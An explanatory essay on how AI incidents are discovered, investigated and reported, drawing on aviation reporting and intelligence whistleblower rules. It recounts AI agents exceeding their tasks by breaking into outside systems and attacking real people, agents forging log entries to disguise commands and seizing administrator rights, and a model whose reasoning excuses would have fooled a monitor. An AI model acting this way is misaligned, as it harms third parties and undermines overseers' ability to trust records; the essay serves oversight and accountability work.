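### Who notices

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

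Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. If the fourth case had been reportable in California, the 15-day reporting period would have started when staff found it, about seven months after it happened.

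Preparing for an outside review exposed an incident that the company's own search had missed. That is a good argument for such reviews, even though METR didn't find the incident. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to records and staff for a separate inquiry, initially for eight weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month, when models it was testing acted against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. On 28 July its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

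The institute notified GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with it to inform the affected users. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Few organisations would disclose their own mistakes that quickly, although the institute had reason to expect that some of the people affected would talk about the incident.

An air-gapped network lacks both of these sources of warning, because no traffic leaves it for the internet and no outsider receives a suspicious message and complains. If the triage model ignores an important message, the failure can stay hidden until somebody has another reason to look for that message.

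### The classified route

The White House's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or the loss or spillage of data. The definition includes malfunctions and attacks. But the memorandum never uses the term again, so it neither requires anyone to report an incident nor names anyone to receive the report.

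The definition is also narrow. A model that has missed 5% of priority documents since its first day hasn't degraded, though an official might call that a malfunction. The definition also excludes illegal surveillance by operators if the model itself works perfectly. The governance policy due in September was supposed to include reporting requirements, but no public version identifies who should receive the reports. The classified annex may do so, which would help officials who can read it but not outsiders trying to find out whether anyone is following it.

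Older laws partly fill the gap. Intelligence agencies must tell the congressional intelligence committees about any "significant intelligence failure" and promptly report illegal intelligence activities to them. Executive orders also require the agencies to report possibly unlawful activities to the Intelligence Oversight Board, whose members the president appoints from outside the government. These rules were not written for AI, but they apply whether or not a model was involved.

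The agency makes the first decision about what counts as significant. Missing one arms shipment might qualify if people died as a result, but officials could also call it an ordinary gap in coverage and never mention the threshold. A combat unit's targeting system might fall outside these rules, which concern intelligence. If the agency does not report a failure, the committee has to hear about it from someone who works there.

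### Taking an urgent concern to Congress

An intelligence employee can't simply bring classified logs to a member of Congress. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act provides a legal route for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. A difference of opinion about public policy doesn't count. IC OIG, the office of the intelligence community's inspector general, describes how the process works:

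1. A current or former employee or contractor of an intelligence agency sends the complaint to the inspector general and states an intention to report to Congress.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint meets the legal definition and appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
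4. If the complaint concerns an urgent matter but doesn't appear credible, the employee can still take it to the committees through the inspector general's office, following the director's security guidance.

The office received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress. The inspector general decided that three weren't urgent concerns and that two complainants had no standing. Another complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. Few complaints seem to reach Congress, but this doesn't prove that the office is suppressing them. One of the three complaints judged not urgent, for example, was about an individual employment dispute.

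The analyst with the triage logs would have a better case than most. When the inspector general rejected another complaint, the office cited the complainant's lack of firsthand knowledge and supporting documents. More evidence arrived after the 14-day review ended, and the office said it might use its other powers to investigate. It has also warned that delays in getting records from agencies can hold up urgent concerns, so an analyst who could specify which logs to request would save time. The agency might still argue that where to set the threshold is a matter of policy.

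People who work for an AI supplier are in a weaker position. One of the complainants without standing had accused a defence contractor of misusing Top Secret information. The complainant's employer wasn't part of the intelligence community, so the office referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances could face the same problem, since the company's agreement with the Pentagon doesn't cover the department's intelligence agencies.

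Employees also have to consider how reporting might affect their careers. The office completed six investigations into alleged reprisals in those six months, partly upholding one claim and rejecting the rest. It was still evaluating 28 requests to review other agencies' decisions on reprisal complaints. Some of the rejected claims may have deserved rejection, but these figures would do little to encourage an analyst deciding whether to speak up.

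### Disputes over delay

The deadlines have failed in politically sensitive cases. In August 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it in late September, about a month after the director did and only after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

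A more recent dispute involved the fourth step. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint an intelligence official filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, still hadn't reached Congress. The inspector general's office had judged one allegation not credible and reached no conclusion about another. The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of failing to provide the necessary security guidance. Gabbard said nobody had told her until December that she needed to provide it. Senior members of Congress saw a redacted version of the complaint in early February.

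The public can't tell whether the allegations had merit, but the dispute showed that the law sets no deadline for the director's guidance, even when the complaint is about the director. This weakness would also affect a complaint that a director had expanded an AI system despite warnings about its errors. Congress could require the guidance within seven days and have someone else provide it when the director has a conflict of interest.

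### What governments have admitted

No government appears to have officially disclosed a specific failure of an AI model deployed on a classified network. The classified evaluation of Maven may describe such failures, but the public version of its findings covers only management.

Officials have occasionally released information about performance. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that seemed to be about 90% accurate. Its accuracy was closer to 25% when it had to recognise missiles from a different angle, and it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in an Army unit using Maven correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are more informative than anything the inspectors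 general have published about Maven, but they describe general performance and don't explain any particular mistake or its consequences.

A case involving an older automated weapon is a better example of disclosure. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile and shot it down near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. In May 2004, the British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry. One of the causes it found was that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq.

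The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written rather than rules learned from data, but its software was just as secret. The inquiry shows that a government can explain why a classified system failed without publishing how to defeat it. But in that case the government had two deaths and a wreck to explain. When a triage model fails to flag a message, the failure is less visible, so a government can more easily stay silent about it.

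### METR's six days at OpenAI

Companies have been more open than governments about AI incidents, though mostly on conditions they set. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, and METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

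OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed that METR wouldn't judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem, so readers could learn how the agents behaved but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

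OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and it couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity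 on the board.

The audited party chose the records, but METR used a second set to estimate how many were missing. Other investigators could do the same. For example, an inspector investigating the triage model could pick messages from the interception equipment's records and look for each one in the triage log.

The comparison works only if nobody has tampered with both sets. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries the agents had made to disguise commands they ran. The ones it found were small and easy to spot. But by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, the agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. Sending copies of the logs to a separate machine as events happen, or making a cryptographic commitment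 to the logs every hour, would have reduced this doubt.

The researchers couldn't have covered the material in six days without AI help, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on that model. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and acknowledged that it might have missed deliberate deception. For the most important conclusions, an investigator should also use a model from a different developer, if the company or agency allows it.

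OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning in its private version, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

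METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Its wish to be invited back was a more serious source of pressure. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from bringing in investigators, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. This admission helps readers weigh the report, but an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to consider whether its findings would put companies off inviting investigators.

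America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chooses the scope of its investigations into air crashes, can subpoena records, and publishes its findings without needing the airline's consent. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge but don't write the conclusions. METR's approach is closer to a good consultant's report than to an NTSB investigation, although AI companies don't yet have to accept either. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

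### The British institute investigates its own test

The UK institute didn't need anyone's permission to see the records of its incident, because it had run the test. In August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. The October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), focused on the most serious run and investigated why the model had behaved as it did.

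The institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Anthropic did its own analysis, and the two sides discussed their findings as they worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the main transcript and those of eight other runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. Both organisations published on 23 October.

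| | METR at OpenAI | The UK institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 full transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Full transcripts of its own test | Transcripts of nine runs from the institute's test |
| Who chose them | OpenAI, which added more after METR's criticism | The institute | The institute held them and agreed the terms of access |
| What readers didn't get | Most raw reasoning and some training details | Identifying details and an explanation from the training process | Sensitive details of the people and organisations affected |

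Because the institute had kept the records, its researchers could replay the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's running summary of its work, added facts suggesting that its target was a real person, and let the model continue. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, with up to 16 facts added. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Six of the seven models they tested this way often showed the same inconsistency.

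Asking a model what it would have done is poor evidence of what it did, so anyone investigating an AI incident needs the original records and a working copy of the same model. METR had the records but no working copy of the main model in the OpenAI incident, so it couldn't run this experiment on that model.

The October report also gives a reason to doubt automatic monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that similar reasoning in an earlier incident at Anthropic would probably have kept the company's monitor from raising an alarm. A monitor that accepts the excuses in a model's reasoning is a weak substitute for one that records what the model did.

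The institute was examining its own test, so it had a motive to blame the model more than the test. But it admitted that it had left internet access open and misconfigured some of the tasks, and it said in its August account that human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes in several cases. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) repeats that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic had the opposite motive, because a badly designed test would make its model look better. Readers can compare the two analyses because they were published together, although the two groups had discussed their findings beforehand.

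Neither report fully explains how training produced the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues considered that question outside their scope and noted that answering it would require detailed information about Anthropic's training. The institute has given METR the transcripts for a separate review, which should show whether someone who had no part in running the test or building the model reaches the same conclusions.

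### How pilots report mistakes

The UK institute found its incident because a security system raised an alarm. But many failures are visible only to the people using a system, who may have made a mistake themselves. Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction on the approach. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

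The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, agreed to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives a name and contact details.
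2. At least two experienced analysts read the report. They can call the person to ask questions.
3. NASA removes the identifying details and returns them to the reporter with a date stamp, which serves as proof of filing.
4. If the problem is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also adds many reports, without names, to a public database.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who filed them. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will still record the violation but waive the penalty, provided the person filed within 10 days and the violation wasn't deliberate. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence, or to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits stop the programme from protecting reckless pilots while still giving honest ones a reason to report.

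NASA has received more than two million reports. About 400 arrived each month in the early years, and thousands do now. Online forms, airlines' own reporting programmes and growth in air travel explain some of the increase, so these numbers alone don't show how much the immunity helped.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected them from punishment for most honest mistakes. By the Danish air traffic service's own count, controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, and managers campaigned for it, so immunity wasn't the only cause. But errors can't have become 65 times as common in a year, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting what they had previously kept to themselves.

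### Would it work on a secret network?

An analyst who raised the triage model's threshold to reduce an impossible workload is in a similar position to the pilot who descended too early. The analyst knows exactly what happened but fears the consequences of admitting it. Limited immunity could help with that, but it can't help with failures nobody has noticed. The expected number of reports is roughly

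failures × share noticed × share reported

Suppose the model misses 500 priority documents in a year, and analysts later find 2% of them and report half of those. The agency receives five reports, or nine if immunity raises the share reported to 90%. If analysts also search past intercepts after every surprise and find 10% of the misses, it receives 45. An agency that wants to learn about its model's failures should therefore fund those searches as well as protect the people who report.

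The reports still wouldn't reveal the miss rate. An increase from five reports to nine could mean that the model had become worse or that analysts had become more willing to speak up. NASA's reports have the same limitation. Such reports are useful for identifying a type of failure, such as a confusing instruction or a threshold that officials quietly raise, but measuring how common it is requires a random sample.

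Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. An unnamed report from one of America's many thousands of airline pilots is fairly anonymous. If only six people have access to a compartment, their manager can probably use a report's date and subject to guess who wrote it. The agency could combine reports from several programmes and delay them by some months, but a delay would be dangerous if a reported fault was still causing harm.

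The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, and the pilot can appeal if it breaks the promise. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, mainly fears losing a security clearance. Federal law already forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but after Egan the courts offer little help, and the intelligence inspector general has a backlog of reprisal decisions to review. A written promise of immunity would protect an analyst much less than a pilot unless someone outside the agency could enforce it.

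Finding a neutral recipient for reports looks easier. An inspector general can recommend discipline and refer people for prosecution, so analysts may see that office as an enforcer, as pilots see the FAA. A government-funded research centre with cleared staff and no power to punish anyone might be a better choice. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such centres, already works with the FAA on aviation safety data and collects anonymised reports of incidents involving AI systems. But MITRE depends on government contracts, including some from defence and intelligence agencies, so it would need secure funding for this work.

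The recipient would have to pass lessons on to people who aren't cleared for the original case. For the missed arms shipment, it could tell other agencies that raising a threshold made a model ignore important messages, and advise them to require a second official's approval for any change. That warning contains nothing about the shipment, the language of the messages or how the agency obtained them. Some failures would be harder to describe safely, such as a model failing to understand a particular code.

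The U.S. Air Force already investigates serious aircraft accidents separately for safety and legal purposes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force keeps their statements and the board's analysis from the public and out of disciplinary proceedings. A second board gathers the legal evidence and usually publishes a report. When an injured pilot sued the makers of his plane's ejection equipment, the companies requested confidential statements from the safety investigation. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold them.

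An intelligence agency could adapt the Air Force's system for serious AI failures. In the case of the shipment, the official who raised the threshold could speak freely to safety investigators trying to prevent a repetition. A separate investigator would give the legislative committee the logs, the dates and the effect of the change, without using the official's confidential statement. A crashed aircraft is hard to conceal, but an AI failure may not be, so the agency would also need a rule that triggered an inquiry automatically. For instance, the rule could apply whenever the agency learned from an outside source something that was already in intercepts the model hadn't flagged. Otherwise, the managers responsible for the model would decide whether anyone investigated it.
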